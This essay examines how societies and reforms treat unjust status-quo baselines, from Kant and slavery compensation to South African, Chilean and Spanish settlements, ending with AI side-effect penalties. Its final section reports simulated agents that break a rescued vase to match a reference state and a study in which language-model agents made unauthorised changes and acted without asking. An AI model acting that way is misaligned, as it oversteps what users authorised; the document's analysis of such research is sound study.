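Suppose today's society scores 40 for justice, and a modest reform would certainly raise it to 50. Reformers believe the ideal society would score 90, but pursuing it would first lower the score to 25, where it would stay if the transition failed. Ignoring the time the transition takes, they should choose it over the modest reform only if its chance of success is above about 38 per cent. If the transition has ten stages and they have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, their chance of success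 is 35 per cent. With five stages it would be 59 per cent. The ideal may also change during the transition, as technology changes or people learn more about justice.

In *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, Carroll disagrees with Gaus and his co-author Keith Hankins about why disagreement over the ideal causes trouble. He thinks the problem is entirely one of knowledge, but accepts that the target and the way to it are much harder to identify than defenders of Simmons's view suggest.

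Gaus's argument supports the modest reform, which scores 50, over the long march, but it doesn't support staying at 40. People know the status quo best, but knowing that it is unjust is no reason to keep it. Like the presumption in favour of inherited institutions, the argument is strongest against large changes that can't be undone.

The status quo is easier to defend as a baseline if every small change to it makes things worse. This would happen at the mill if the damage were $50 a sack instead of $60. The valley's total would then be $400 a week today. Rival mills alone would reduce it to −$800, and making A pay would reduce it to $337.50, but both reforms together would raise it to $450. A council that judged only by the total and tried one reform at a time would never change anything, so it should make both changes at once. Wrongs matter as well as the total. Making A pay would spare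 B a loss of $2,000 a week, so a council that cares about wrongs would do it even if it could never break up the monopoly.

### Kant's permissive law

Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) gives the clearest old model of provisionally accepting an unjust status quo. Kant lists six prohibitions as preliminary articles for ending war. Some apply at once, such as the ban on peace treaties that secretly reserve a reason for another war. Others allow delay. These cover standing armies, the acquisition of one state by another through inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, and war debts, which Kant thought would eventually drag innocent states into bankruptcy.

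Kant's ban on acquiring states forbids further acquisitions and implies that rulers who have already acquired states must give them back their freedom. Rulers may postpone this if doing it too early would defeat its purpose. But Brecher (2025), in *Kant on Permissive Law*, stresses that they may not put it off "to a nonexistent date" (Kant's phrase was *ad calendas graecas*).

In a later footnote Kant applies the same idea to unjust constitutions. Rulers may leave one in place until the country is ready for a better one, because even a poor legal order is better than none and a hasty reform might bring anarchy. Brecher says Kant probably had in mind Joseph II of Austria, who imposed reforms so fast that he had to withdraw most of those in Hungary just before he died in 1790. Rulers must still keep reforming. Because Kant was protecting legal order rather than the people who had benefited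 from the old regime, he also thought that if an unlawful revolution produced a better constitution, nobody would be allowed to force the people back to the old one.

Scholars disagree about what Kant permits. In an influential 1982 essay, Reinhard Brandt argued that a permissive law provisionally allows something that remains wrong, because a legal order has to start somewhere. Christoph Horn similarly thinks that the law lets someone violate other people's freedom so long as the idea of right supports him. Brecher replies that the permission is part of the prohibition, as in a rule that nobody may fish in the river before June. On this reading, a ruler who waits breaks the law only if he has no good reason to wait. Joachim Hruschka thinks that Kant changed his mind in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) and used permissive laws there to explain how people can acquire property at all. That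 dispute mostly does not affect the passages on peace.

Brecher's reading fits the text better, since Kant says that these delays aren't exceptions to the rule of right. But it is harder on the victims. If the delay is permitted, Brecher says, other states may not force the holder to restore freedom at once, and the holder may resist if they try. The holder would also usually decide whether the time is ripe. Kant's permissive law makes the status quo a conditional default, but without a court above the states, the status quo could easily become a disagreement point. In the valley, the council should therefore set a date for the end of A's delay, state the reason for the delay, and charge A rent until then.

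Rulers have often claimed that a people wasn't ready for freedom. Burke's case for ending slavery slowly rested partly on that claim, and colonial governments made it so regularly that the United Nations General Assembly declared in 1960 that lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Kant had already objected to it in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He accepted that circumstances might force rulers to delay freeing people for a long time, but he rejected the principle that those people were unfit for freedom, because people can become ready for freedom only by first being free. By the same reasoning, A may keep the land until it has brought in the wheat, but not until B has learned to farm 70 acres, because B can't learn that on 10.

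## Political settlements that accepted unjust starting points

Kant left rulers to judge when they could safely give up what they had no right to hold. In practice, opponents of unjust holdings have usually had to bargain with the holders, who could fight back or obstruct. The resulting settlements have often left some unjust holdings or powers in place for a while, or paid the holders to give them up.

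### Britain pays the slaveholders

When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in August 1833, it also voted £20 million in compensation for the slaveholders. Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022) describes this as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition, which freed more than 800,000 people. The government borrowed £15 million from a group of City financiers and issued government stock for the rest. According to *Unequal*, a blog post by the law firm Leigh Day, the £20 million was about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, taxpayers didn't finish paying off the debt until 2015, and none of the money went to the people who were freed.

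Parliament also made most of the freed people work for their old masters without pay for up to six more years, which it called apprenticeship. The cash paid to the owners covered less than half of the value officials had put on the slaves, and the freed people's unpaid work made up part of the difference.

Officials set a different rate of compensation for each colony, based on recent local slave prices. By Anson and Bennett's figures, this came to about £31 per enslaved person in Mauritius and £21 in Barbados. The state was using the slave market as its baseline. The act's full title described the owners as "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves".

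Researchers on University College London's Legacies of British Slavery project have traced the compensation money and documented awards to 46,000 slave-owners, according to their submission to the REF, the official assessment of British university research. Church Times' *Clergy gained compensation equivalent to £46 million today, at abolition of slavery* (2020) reports that 96 of the claimants were Anglican priests. Most recipients of government stock sold it quickly. Anson and Bennett found that by 1844 almost none of the £3.4 million they studied was still held by the people who had received or collected it.

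Slaveholders had considerable influence over the terms. Quartz reports that John Gladstone, a slave-owner and former chairman of the West India Association, helped to calculate the compensation. The government had first proposed lending the planters £15 million and keeping apprentices for twelve years. The planters' allies got the loan changed to a larger gift, and abolitionists got the apprenticeship halved. Slaves took no part in these talks, although their rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 had convinced many people in Britain that slavery couldn't last. The Jamaican authorities executed more than 300 people for the rebellion.

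The money won votes in Parliament and gave the colonial assemblies a reason to cooperate, because slave owners could not collect until their colony had passed its own law to carry out abolition. Owners in Barbados and the Virgin Islands had to wait because those colonies were slow to pass one.

Abolition may not have required such large concessions to slaveholders. They had lost seats in the Commons after the Reform Act of 1832, and Antigua's legislature gave up apprenticeship voluntarily. But abolitionists couldn't know how long they would have to fight without compensation, and each year of delay would have kept 800,000 people in slavery. That may justify paying the owners, but it doesn't explain why Parliament paid nothing to the slaves.

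Campaigners in Britain and unrest in the colonies made the apprenticeship of formerly enslaved people hard to sustain, and it ended in 1838, two years early for field workers. The rest of the settlement was not revised, and the slave owners kept their compensation.

### Haiti pays France

In Haiti, the former slaves and their descendants paid the compensation. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had begun a revolution in 1791, and in 1804 they founded an independent country. France refused to recognise it for 21 years. In July 1825 a French envoy arrived with a squadron of warships and an ordinance from King Charles X. France would recognise Haiti if it paid 150 million francs in five yearly instalments to compensate the former colonists, and halved its customs duties on French trade. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted.

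Haiti couldn't afford even the first instalment of 30 million francs, so it borrowed the money from French bankers, who kept 6 million as their fee. In 1838 France reduced the remaining debt to 60 million and gave Haiti thirty years to pay, but Haiti was still paying off the indemnity and the loan in the 1880s. The New York Times calculated in 2022 that the two together had cost Haitians 112 million francs, about $560 million in today's money. In 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians to study the indemnity but didn't promise to repay it.

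Haiti's payments to France bought diplomatic recognition and made a French invasion much less likely. France measured the colonists' losses from what they had owned before the revolution, not from the status quo in 1825, when Haiti was free and its people held the land. Counting from existing holdings would have helped the Haitians. France's warships changed the disagreement point (what would happen without a deal), since refusing the terms might have meant a blockade or a war.

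Boyer's government accepted the terms to secure Haiti's independence, but most Haitians had no say in them. In 1826 Boyer issued a Rural Code that tied farm workers to plantations, partly to produce the exports that would pay the debt.

### Slovo's sunset clause

In mid-1992, talks between South Africa's white government and the African National Congress (ANC) had broken down, and thousands of people were dying in political violence. Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and one of the ANC's leading strategists, then published an article called "Negotiations: What Room for Compromise?" He argued that the ANC wasn't dealing with a defeated enemy, so it couldn't expect to dictate terms.

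Slovo proposed a "sunset clause" that would guarantee the old rulers a share in government for a fixed number of years. He was also willing to protect civil servants' contracts or pensions and to offer an amnesty to people who disclosed what they had done. But he ruled out any concession that would permanently block majority rule, such as a lasting veto for the white minority. So he was prepared to let people temporarily keep jobs they had gained under apartheid, in exchange for a government that could eventually replace them.

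The interim constitution of 1993 mostly followed this plan. Any party with 5 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet, and any party with 20 per cent could name a deputy president. The arrangement was to end in 1999. The National Party, which had run apartheid, won just over 20 per cent of the vote in 1994, so its leader F. W. de Klerk became a deputy president. He took his party out of the government in 1996.

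Albertus and Menaldo criticize this transition in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), saying that the National Party "basically had veto power over the institutional design of the country". That is a fair description of the 1993 talks, but it is less true of the final constitution, which an elected assembly wrote in 1996. The ANC had to respect 34 principles agreed in advance and needed some votes from other parties, but the old government could no longer stop the talks and fall back on apartheid.

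### Amnesty and the AZAPO case

The interim constitution also promised an amnesty for political crimes. Parliament made it conditional in 1995. Applicants had to appear before a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and disclose everything relevant, and their crimes had to have a political objective. The committee received about 7,000 applications and refused most of them.

A successful applicant for amnesty couldn't be prosecuted or sued for damages, and the state also escaped liability for his acts. The Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO) and relatives of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's family, challenged this in the Constitutional Court and lost in July 1996. Judge Ismail Mahomed held that the interim constitution authorised the amnesty. He reasoned that offenders had little incentive to tell the truth without it, and that the settlement might never have happened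 if those who had served the old government had expected prison. But he wrote that every decent person must feel "grave discomfort" at letting such people go free.

Mahomed accepted an injustice without calling it just, and he thought the state could offer the victims reparations in other ways. The commission later recommended paying each victim more than R100,000 over six years. In 2003 the government decided on a single payment of R30,000, less than a third of that amount, although the killers who qualified for amnesty received everything the bargain had promised them.

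People who didn't get amnesty were supposed to face trial, but very few have. A commission of inquiry is investigating whether officials obstructed those prosecutions. allAfrica's *More Arrests Expected in Tembisa Hospital Scandal* (2026), a round-up of South African news, reports that President Cyril Ramaphosa has extended the commission's term to March 2027. If officials did obstruct the cases, offenders received protection that was not part of the negotiated settlement.

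### Land and section 25

The sunset clause applied to government posts, not to land. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution protects property without any expiry date, but it allows the state to expropriate land for reform if it pays "just and equitable" compensation. A court must consider the history of how the owner got the property as well as its market value, among other factors. People who lost land after 19 June 1913 through racially discriminatory laws are entitled to restitution or other redress, as far as an act of Parliament provides for it.

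South Africa's 1913 cutoff for land restitution comes from the Natives Land Act, which reserved about 7 per cent of the country for its African majority. Whites had taken much of the land before then, and restitution doesn't cover those seizures. The state can address them only by redistributing land more generally.

The government's land audit of 2017 found that white people owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals, and Africans 4 per cent. These figures leave out land owned by companies, trusts, communities and the state. Some agricultural economists also count land bought by the state or privately by black farmers, and estimate that about a quarter of formerly white-owned farmland has changed hands since 1994. The ANC's original target was 30 per cent within five years.

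Bizcommunity's *2025*, a review of land reform that year, reports that the state has spent more than R52 billion on restitution, but more than 5,700 claims from before the 1998 deadline remain unresolved. The state still holds 2.5 million hectares that it acquired for redistribution but hasn't transferred to black farmers. The review attributes the delays to manual record-keeping, poor coordination and a lack of consequences for officials who fail. So the property clause can't be the only reason reform has been slow, since the state could transfer land it already owns without paying anyone.

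The clause may still have helped owners more in practice than its text requires. In a 2016 case, the Land Claims Court awarded an owner R1.5 million for land with a market value of R1.8 million. The Supreme Court of Appeal raised the award to R1.8 million the following year. Officials who expect to pay the market price have little reason to look into how an owner got the land.

### The Expropriation Act

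In December 2021 the government tried to amend section 25 to explicitly allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment got 204 of the 267 votes it needed, so the existing clause remained in place. Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court* notes that both the Democratic Alliance (DA) and the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) voted against the amendment. The DA opposes uncompensated expropriation, and the EFF wanted to go further and put the land in state custody.

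Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law instead, the Expropriation Act, in January 2025. Under section 12(3), it may be just and equitable to pay nothing in some circumstances. The examples include abandoned land, land the owner holds only in the hope that its price will rise, and land worth no more than the state's own investment in it. The list is open-ended but doesn't include theft by an earlier owner, which an official would have to consider under the general requirement to look at the land's history.

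The DA, a member of the governing coalition, and the lobby group AfriForum are among those challenging the Expropriation Act in the Western Cape High Court. Three judges heard the case in August 2026 (Hawker, 2026, in *Unpacked*). According to the Sunday Times' *Presidency defends ‘just and equitable’ standard in Expropriation Act* (2026), Mark Oppenheimer, representing the Rule of Law Project, argued that Parliament was trying to get round the failure of its amendment. He said compensation must be a positive amount, since "You cannot pay an amount of nothing." The president's lawyer, Ngwako Maenetje, replied that paying nothing is only one possible outcome of deciding what is just and equitable.

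Another argument is about the baseline for compensation. In the Sunday Times' *Expropriation Act's no compensation provisions undermine constitution* (2026), AfriForum's lawyer Henk Havenga says that the constitution requires officials to begin with the owner's loss and then adjust it. He fears that officials in about 400 expropriating authorities will now begin by asking whether they can pay nothing. The starting figure matters because not all officials will weigh the evidence perfectly, and many owners can't afford to go to court, so an official's first figure may well be final.

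The parties also disagree about who should have the land during an appeal over the amount of compensation, when whoever holds it has less reason to hurry. Business Day's *Is the right court hearing the DA's land act fight?* (2026) reports that the lawyer for the speaker of the National Assembly thinks the expropriation should go ahead, because automatically suspending it could delay projects in the public interest. The DA thinks this goes too far.

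By October 2026 the court hadn't ruled. The Citizen's *What the ANC, DA, EFF and MK party say on land* (2026) reports that it postponed the case because some lawyers hadn't had a chance to speak. The act takes effect only when the president proclaims a date, and Bandla's *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case* (2026) quotes Judge Vincent Saldanha still referring to its "eventual application" during the hearing. Meanwhile, the courts continue to protect owners. Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating occupied land after the owner had won an eviction order.

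### Chile's inherited constitution

Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote Chile's 1980 constitution and held a plebiscite on it without an electoral register. In 1984 Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat who later became president, proposed that the opposition set aside the question of whether the constitution was legitimate and accept it as a fact and a starting point. Pinochet's opponents used the constitution's rules to defeat him in October 1988, when about 56 per cent voted against giving him another eight years in power.

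The opposition then negotiated 54 amendments with the outgoing government, and voters approved them in July 1989. The changes removed a ban on Marxist parties and raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38. But nine appointed senators remained, the president still couldn't dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet stayed on as army commander until 1998.

Chile's electoral system gave each district two seats. The leading list won both only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next, so if two lists got 60 and 35 per cent of the vote, each won one seat. In the 1989 election Aylwin's coalition still won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats. But the Senate also had nine appointed members, which left the coalition two seats short of a majority of the 47.

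The appointed senators lasted until 2005, when Congress abolished their seats and let the president dismiss military commanders. By then centre-left governments had been able to influence some of the appointments, so the right had less to lose by giving up the seats. This is close to what Buchanan would predict, since the right became willing to negotiate over a privilege when it stopped being useful. Congress didn't replace the two-seat system until 2015.

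Huge protests in Chile in 2019 led the parties to offer a vote on a new constitution, and 78 per cent of voters said in 2020 that they wanted one. An elected convention with a strong left wing wrote a draft, which about 62 per cent of voters rejected in September 2022. A council dominated by the right wrote another, and about 56 per cent rejected it in December 2023. So the 1980 constitution, much amended, is still in force.

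Each time, voters compared the old constitution with one particular draft, not with justice, so the results don't show that they endorsed Pinochet's work. A majority can want something new and still reject every proposal it sees, which leaves the old text in force by default. The surviving constitution has changed somewhat since Pinochet, and in 2022 Congress also lowered the majority needed to amend it to four-sevenths, so future reformers won't need to agree on a whole new text.

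### Spain's amnesty

Spain's amnesty of October 1977 began largely as a demand of the dictatorship's opponents, who wanted their comrades out of prison. The first parliament elected after Francisco Franco's death passed it by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions. Communists and Socialists voted for it, and the Communist trade unionist Marcelino Camacho, who had spent years in Franco's prisons, spoke for it. But the law also covered crimes that officials and police had committed against people's rights.

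Supporters could reasonably say that the amnesty allowed Spain to make its transition without returning to civil war. The army was still full of Franco's officers, and some of them attempted a coup in 1981. But the politicians who voted for the amnesty could not speak for everyone. Many thousands of the dictatorship's victims lay in unmarked graves, and their families had spent decades afraid to ask where they were buried.

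The Historical Memory Law of 2007 declared Franco's political courts illegitimate, offered help with exhumations and ordered the removal of the regime's symbols from public buildings. It left the amnesty in place. The judge Baltasar Garzón tried to investigate the disappearances in 2008 and was put on trial for exceeding his powers. The Supreme Court acquitted him in 2012 but held that he had been wrong to open the case.

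The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 went further. It annulled the convictions by Franco's political courts and made the state responsible for finding the dead. It also requires judges to interpret the amnesty in line with international law, which doesn't allow amnesties for crimes against humanity. But it didn't repeal the amnesty, and Spanish courts have convicted nobody for the dictatorship's crimes. Parliament can change the amnesty by an ordinary vote, but in practice it has protected most of the people who could have stood trial until they died.

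### Democracies with autocrats' constitutions

To measure how common such arrangements are, Albertus and Menaldo examined every transition to democracy from 1800 to 2006. In 80 of the 122 cases, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had written. The share rose from about 55 per cent (18 of 33) before 1950 to about 70 per cent afterwards. In 26 of the 80 cases, the country later replaced the constitution while it was still a democracy. Some countries appear more than once because they lost democracy and returned to it.

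Their explanation is that dictators and their business allies don't always prefer dictatorship. A dictator can lose everything to a rival general, and a rich family can lose its land to a dictator. Both may be better off in a democracy whose constitution protects them. Dictators and their allies therefore tend to give up power when they are strong enough to set the terms, such as appointed legislators, biased electoral rules, immunity from prosecution and a requirement that constitutional amendments pass by large majorities.

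The book argues that democracies that start with a constitution left by outgoing rulers are less responsive to ordinary voters and redistribute less than others, though it reports that they score well on checks and balances. Outgoing rulers who leave such a constitution fare better afterwards, and major changes to it tend to come when the old guard weakens or dies. Sweden, one of the book's long case studies, became a democracy in 1911 under an inherited constitution and didn't replace it until 1974. Albertus and Menaldo connect this with the country's late move to equality.

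The data suggest that protecting the old elite can slow redistribution, but they are weaker evidence that the constitution is the cause. Elites strong enough to write the rules usually have other sources of power, such as land, newspapers and banks, and would probably have slowed redistribution under any constitution. Albertus and Menaldo reply that informal power also exists in democracies where dictators did not write the constitution, which makes the difference between the two groups harder to detect. That is true if such power is equally common in both. If it is more common where dictators wrote the constitution, some effects of informal power will be mistaken for effects of the constitution.

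The coding is also crude. A constitution counts as inherited if it dates from before the transition, so Chile's stays in that category however many times Congress amends it. Spain counts too, though its inherited rules lasted only a year before an elected parliament wrote the 1978 constitution. Albertus and Menaldo cite proportional representation as a provision that helped Franco's allies in Spain, but it also let Communists into parliament.

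South Africa is the book's opening example of a democracy flawed from the start, yet it isn't among the 122 transitions. This is probably because the list comes from a dataset that generally counts a country as a democracy only after the ruling party has lost an election and left office, which the ANC had not done by then. A review in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, says the thesis isn't "precisely applicable" to the country.

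### Bargains that failed

Even a perfect list of successful transitions couldn't show that concessions to the old rulers made them possible. Suppose that 30 governments protect the old elite and 15 of them keep the peace, while 10 offer no protection and 5 keep the peace. Half of each group succeeds, so protection makes no difference. But a historian who looked only at the 20 peaceful cases would find protection in 15 of them and might conclude that it was essential. Albertus and Menaldo avoid part of this problem by also studying dictatorships that didn't become democracies, but they have no comparable list of negotiations that broke down or bargains that didn't hold.

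Many political settlements have accepted unjust starting points. In 1999 the government of Sierra Leone made peace at Lomé with the rebel leader Foday Sankoh, whose fighters had cut off the hands of civilians. The government pardoned him, gave him the status of a vice-president and made him chairman of the commission in charge of the country's diamonds. The concessions did not satisfy him, and they let him keep a source of money for weapons. In May 2000 his fighters took hundreds of United Nations peacekeepers hostage, and the war went on until 2002.

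People who benefit from an unjust arrangement sometimes refuse payment to give it up. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln urged the slave states that had stayed in the Union to free their slaves gradually in return for federal payments. Most of their congressmen rejected the offer, and within four years slavery had ended in all of these states without compensation. Britain's slaveholders accepted payment, which is partly why the British case looks like proof that buying out slaveholders works.

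Argentina's military rulers, by comparison, left power in 1983 after losing the Falklands War and could not impose terms. A court convicted five junta leaders in 1985. Military revolts then frightened the government into passing laws that protected most other officers, and President Carlos Menem pardoned the leaders. Congress annulled those laws in 2003, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people without provoking a coup. Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling concluded in 2007 that human rights trials in Latin America had generally not undermined democracy or led to conflict. Countries probably hold trials when the army is already weak, so this evidence doesn't show that South Africa could have held them in 1994. But Argentina's experience does suggest that a protection that was necessary when people agreed to it may become unnecessary within a generation.

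Nobody can observe what would have happened in South Africa if the ANC had refused to share power. But the negotiators had to judge the danger at the time, and Slovo was clearly right that the other side could still fight. It is harder to know whether the ANC could have got better terms on land, because the parties had a reason to exaggerate how badly they would react to losing. As with Cohen's kidnapper, part of the danger was what the old rulers and their supporters were choosing to do.

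### Accepting and endorsing

People accept an unjust baseline when they agree to act on it because every available alternative is worse, and they endorse it when they treat it as settling what everyone is owed. Mahomed accepted the amnesty. The British Parliament came much closer to endorsing slave property when it called the owners "entitled". Acceptance and endorsement can lead to the same payment at first, but only people who merely accepted the baseline have a reason to revise it once the danger has passed.

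Those in power can see this too, which gives them a reason not to sign. If the ANC had promised to protect white civil servants and everyone knew it would dismiss them at the first chance, the promise would have been worthless. Rawls made a related objection that when peace rests only on a balance of forces, each side will break it when the balance shifts. The parties can avoid this problem by writing the revision into the terms, so that later changes follow the agreement instead of breaking it.

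| Settlement | When the protection would end | How people could change it | Who spoke for those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, apprenticeship | 1840 at the latest | Ordinary vote in Parliament | Abolitionists, but no slaves |
| Haiti, indemnity | After five years, on paper | Only with France's agreement | A government facing warships |
| South Africa, shared cabinet | 1999 | Two-thirds majority | The ANC |
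| South Africa, land titles | No date | Two-thirds to change the clause | The ANC |
| Chile, appointed senators | No date | Three-fifths or more | Opposition parties |
| Spain, amnesty | No date | Ordinary vote in parliament | Opposition parties, but few of the families |

None of these settlements came close to Buchanan's rule of unanimity, because only people who could cause trouble had anything like a veto.

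An expiry date is the clearest sign that people accept an arrangement without endorsing it. The arrangement ends unless someone renews it, so those who benefit have to find the votes to keep it. Kant's rulers could postpone reform indefinitely because nobody had set a date. But dates can also work against victims. In South Africa, people who had lost land had to claim it by the end of 1998 or lose the right to do so. Owners faced no deadline, so an owner who resisted for thirty years kept the farm.

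Where a settlement can't set an end date for its unjust terms, later majorities need a realistic way to change them. The formal voting threshold is a poor guide to whether they have one. Changing Spain's amnesty would have taken only an ordinary vote, but each year's delay put more offenders beyond the reach of any court. Chile's rules were worse because appointed senators helped decide whether to keep appointed seats. A high threshold can be reasonable for protecting everyone's basic rights, but people who benefit from a temporary privilege shouldn't have extra votes on whether to keep it.

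Victims also need a part in the settlement, and the kind of part matters. Biko's family got a hearing in the Constitutional Court, which no Jamaican slave got, but the amnesty was already law. If the families had taken part in the negotiations, they might have accepted the amnesty in return for guaranteed reparations, and the government would have found it harder to cut the payments later. They might also have refused, and giving every victim a veto may prevent peace. A fair arrangement could give victims a say over what they receive without letting any one victim block an end to the killing.

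Political parties can give up some claims more easily than others. The ANC had a mandate to give up a few years of its own power, since its voters could judge the deal at the next election. A party's right to give up a family's claim to a particular farm, or a widow's right to know who killed her husband, is much less clear. When leaders have to give up such claims to stop a war, the state on whose behalf they signed should take on the debt to the people who held them. South Africa recognised such a debt when it promised reparations, but it paid only part of it.

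## AI systems built to preserve the existing state of the world

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have protected the existing state of the world to stop robots from breaking objects such as vases. They did not have injustice in mind, unlike the negotiators in South Africa and Spain, who knew which injustices they were leaving in place.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer gives an agent a numerical reward for doing what she wants, and the agent learns whatever behaviour gets the most reward. If she rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it will knock over a vase in its way. She could add a penalty for broken vases, but she would also need one for the lamp, the cat and everything else she forgot to mention. One solution is to penalise change in general, so that the agent leaves alone anything its instructions don't cover.

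### Three reference states

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward at each step. The penalty is a weight times the distance between the current state and a reference state. Suppose making an omelette earns 50 points, taking a short cut that breaks a vase earns 1, and the penalty is 5 points for each object broken. The agent will break two eggs for the omelette, because it still gains 40 points, but it will walk round the vase.

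The reference state is the point from which change is measured, and the obvious choice is the state of the world when the engineer switches the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, and with no penalty it mostly left the dish alone. When it was penalized for departures from the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, since that would have changed the world. This happened with two of the three ways of measuring distance. The third measured only how hard it was to get back to the starting state, which was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty made no difference.

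Another choice of baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the customer eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect, and some versions of the agent put the vase back on the belt to break after rescuing it.

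*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterward. The comparison has to include later effects, though, or the agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty because the vase breaks only later. The paper also notes that each choice of reference state rests on an assumption about the world. The starting state is a good reference if somebody has already arranged things well, and the two states based on inaction are good references if the processes under way are arranging things well.

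### An agent in the land registry

Those assumptions are false in the valley. Suppose an AI agent runs the valley's land register. It earns 20 points for each request it completes and loses 1 point for every acre whose registered owner differs from the reference state. A court order changes the register automatically on the day it takes effect, unless the agent blocks the change that day. In one case, a court has ordered A to return the 60 acres. In the other, nobody has gone to court, and B asks the agent for an old deed that would win in court.

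| Reference state | Court has already ordered the return | B asks for the deed |
|---|---|---|
| The day the agent started | Blocks the order | Hands over the deed, then blocks the order |
| If the agent had never acted | Lets the order through | Hands over the deed, then blocks the order |
| If it did nothing at this step, looking ahead | Lets the order through | Refuses |
| The same, without looking ahead | Lets the order through | Hands over the deed and lets the order through |

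The first agent blocks the order because 60 acres would change hands. The second lets through an order that would have come anyway. But B would never have won without the deed, so the second agent supplies the deed, earns its 20 points, and then blocks the order, like the robot with the vase. If it couldn't block orders, it would refuse to supply the deed, because the 20 points wouldn't make up for the 60-point penalty.

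The third agent also refuses if it expects B to win. If it thought B's chance of winning was below one in three, the expected penalty would be less than 20 and it would help, so B could get its help only with a claim that would probably fail. The fourth agent gives B what B is owed, but only because it can't foresee what the deed will do.

None of these agents judges whether A stole the land. The first agent would have protected B's 70 acres if the village had installed it the day before the seizure, but if installed today it would protect A's 100. The second agent would have let A's family register the seizure and would now let a court reverse it.

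A sensible engineer would add a reward of 100 for carrying out court orders, and the first agent would then obey them. But this works only if she thinks of court orders in advance, and the penalty was meant to cover the cases she doesn't anticipate.

If the reference state updates at every step, the agent also has no reason to correct its own mistakes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens a door on its way to a shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the normal outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back. Similarly, if the registry agent wrongly gives A another 5 acres, the error becomes part of the next day's reference state, and the agent loses 5 points for correcting it.

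The 2020 paper says that the reference state represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and that an agent shouldn't count bad outcomes it didn't cause as its own side effects. That is reasonable for a robot passing through a restaurant. But the sheriff relies on the register to remove B's sheep, so an agent that maintains the register is already involved in the removal, much as Hale would say.

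It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. In a registry where the clerk must enter every order by hand, doing nothing leaves the land with A, so an agent with the second reference state would lose 60 points for obeying the court. Krakovna and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018 about a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash.

### From distance to permission

The researchers offered these experiments, which used small simulated grids, as proofs of concept. Recent papers still use the idea of a reference state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the step-by-step comparison, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action. Designers can specify that action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. If a hospital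 used its present treatments as the reference, the agent would count as harm only what left patients worse off than those treatments do.

Research on language-model agents, which follow written instructions by operating email, calendars and other software, has mostly taken a different approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests of whether agents take risky actions, and outside controls that give each action only the access it needs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges changes by whether the user authorised them, rather than by how far they move the world from a baseline. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks each, with the authorised changes listed in advance. For example, a request to reply to a customer's email about an outage doesn't authorise a comment on the company's internal record of it.

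The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. When a request could refer to more than one thing, they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of cases, although they were instructed to ask. Each model tried each task only once, in a simulated office. The study measured whether a change was authorised, not how much damage it did.

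A permission rule works better than a distance penalty in the valley. B's request authorises the agent to copy the deed, and what a court does with it later isn't the agent's doing. A court order authorises the change of title. So the agent can help correct an injustice without having to judge that the existing title is unjust. But the result depends on who may give permission. If the law lets only registered owners see old deeds, the agent will turn B away.

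*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that measures people's power and counts a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one as an improvement, so it doesn't protect the present distribution. An agent with this objective would favour moving land from A to B even if A had come by all 100 acres honestly. Like Little's criterion, the objective depends only on how much each side has, not on how they got it.

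### Reading people's wishes from the state of the world

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the state of the world is evidence about what people want, because when a robot arrives in a place where people have been living, the place is "already optimized for what humans want". If someone has been walking around a room for a long time and the vase in it is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

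The algorithm considers many things Alice might have wanted, works out how likely each would have been to produce the present state, and chooses the most likely. In simulations, it avoided the vase without being told to. It also inferred from apples in a basket beside some trees that Alice wanted apples, and went on picking them. The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked, because its survival then gave no evidence about her wishes.

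Inferring a person's wishes from the state of her own home is reasonable when she is the only one who has shaped it. Shah and colleagues assumed a single human and left environments shaped by several people with different goals to future work. They also noted that the inferred wishes will usually favour keeping things as they are.

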